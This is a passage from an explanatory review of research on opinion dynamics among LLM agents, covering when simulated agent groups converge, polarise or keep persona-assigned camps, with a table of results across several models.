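A group that hasn't agreed isn't necessarily polarised, and interaction can't have caused the polarisation if the camps were already in the prompts. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of LLM agents drift towards consensus unless researchers induce confirmation bias. Newer models mostly behave the same way. Yang started two communities on opposite sides of an issue, and with ordinary prompts the gap between them shrank to 38–55 per cent of its original size. When the prompts induced confirmation bias, the gap stayed the same or grew slightly.

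The best evidence on why opinion camps form comes from comparing agents that talk to each other with agents that never do. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, asked ten agents about subsidies for electric vehicles. A six-question survey scored each agent between −1 and +1 after every round. When all agents started neutral, none of the populations polarised within 30 rounds.

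The researchers then gave five agents personas strongly in favour of subsidies and five strongly against. The table shows the standard deviation of opinions after 20 rounds. For comparison, two equal camps at −0.7 and +0.7 would have a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
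| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side, so the personas created the camps. Discussion weakened the camps in four of the five models. Gemini was the exception, but the difference was small and based on three runs per condition.

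The control also changes how other results can be interpreted. With a milder mix of personas, group labels and an instruction to favour one's own group raised GPT-4.1's standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.58. Agents with the same personas reached 0.60 without any discussion, so the labels and instruction may only have stopped the discussion from bringing agents together, and not polarised them through group identity.

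In the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, a variant of the DeGroot model, each agent averages its neighbours' opinions but also moves part of the way back to its own starting opinion. This shows how a persona can sustain disagreement. If the three agents in the earlier example move 10 per cent of the way back in each round, the gap between the two ends settles at 22 per cent of its original size instead of vanishing. If they move 30 per cent of the way back, it settles at 52 per cent. The remaining disagreement grows smoothly with the size of this return, so a lasting split of this kind involves no tipping point. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that this model gave the best fit for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in the discussions with milder personas.

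Personality instructions also affect whether agents agree. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* and found that societies with varied personalities held more widely spread opinions but were less segregated into camps than societies of similar agents, which tended to become echo chambers where everyone agreed. A wide spread of opinion therefore does not by itself show that a society is polarised.

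### Extreme agreement

Interaction often pushes a whole group to one side. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, paired each group of 25 agents with a run where the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The agents ran on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and discussed contested topics for ten rounds. Even when the agents were alone, the variance in their opinions fell by 44 per cent on average. Groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs, and with more extreme opinions. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side.

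This resembles the radical consensus in the model of Pérez-Martínez and colleagues more than its polarised state. It is also close to what psychologists call group polarisation, where discussion strengthens a group's initial leaning, but that effect does not appear reliably in LLM groups. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested for it in 24 configurations and found an average shift of −0.09 scale points. No discussion rule clearly increased the shift.

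### Can interaction alone create camps?

Agents could create a lasting split if they moved away from those they disagreed with. Yang found no such tendency in five recent models, which either moved towards a hostile neighbour or did not move. Dhayalkar found that in smaller models, 5 to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer's opinion. These updates sometimes widened the range of opinions for a round, but the populations drifted mainly towards the model's bias.

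Changing trust may also keep agents from agreeing. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulates simple learning agents that meet in pairs and track how much they trust each other. Agreement builds trust, and an agent learns the opposite of what a distrusted agent tells it. Populations with random starting opinions can then split into two camps without any built-in group bias. When the researchers tested a language model's individual responses, opinions moved in the predicted direction 95 per cent of the time and trust 86 per cent. They did not run a population of LLM agents, so it is still unknown whether one would split in the same way.

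Agents that choose their own contacts may also separate. *Agent-based Modeling* reports that Piao and colleagues (2025) saw polarisation emerge in networks that thousands of LLM agents formed themselves. Choice had a more limited effect in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4.1 agents could choose which peers to hear. They chose peers with similar opinions, which kept existing camps further apart, but being able to choose did not create camps when the agents started out neutral.

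In the experiments of El and colleagues, groups began with weak opinions and then moved towards either consensus or polarisation. The prompts labelled some neighbours as friendly and others as unfriendly, which gave the groups a possible basis for division. Agents moved towards friendly neighbours' opinions more strongly than they moved away from unfriendly neighbours' opinions, and this favoured consensus. It is hard to judge how common polarisation was, because the researchers set the boundaries between indifference, polarisation and consensus so that each category contained the same number of observations.

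LLM agents that interact in pairs can stay divided if they start that way. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) studied debates between two agents at a time. Opposing opinions could survive when most links joined like-minded agents, while more mixed networks helped agents converge. The program also moved an agent one step away from any opinion it rejected, so some repulsion was built into the rules. In an earlier study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), even populations that started polarised always converged on a single opinion.

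No study has yet tested whether opposing camps last longer under pairwise or group exchange. Yang's work comes closest. In it, groups of six agents exchanged written arguments for four rounds. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 converged, while those running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen stayed widely split. An agent's response to a whole group predicted these outcomes better than its response to one neighbour. DeepSeek responded most strongly to a single neighbour's number but hardly at all to a group's arguments.

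Yang suggests that agents may respond to agreement among their neighbours as well as to the sum of their separate influences. However, the comparison varies both the number of neighbours and the form of the messages, and the negative relationship between the two responses across 15 models could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The comparison also does not show whether five neighbours would have the same effect in separate conversations. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues predict that sparse groups can help camps survive and dense groups can unite them, but testing this with LLM agents would require changing how they meet while keeping their contacts the same.
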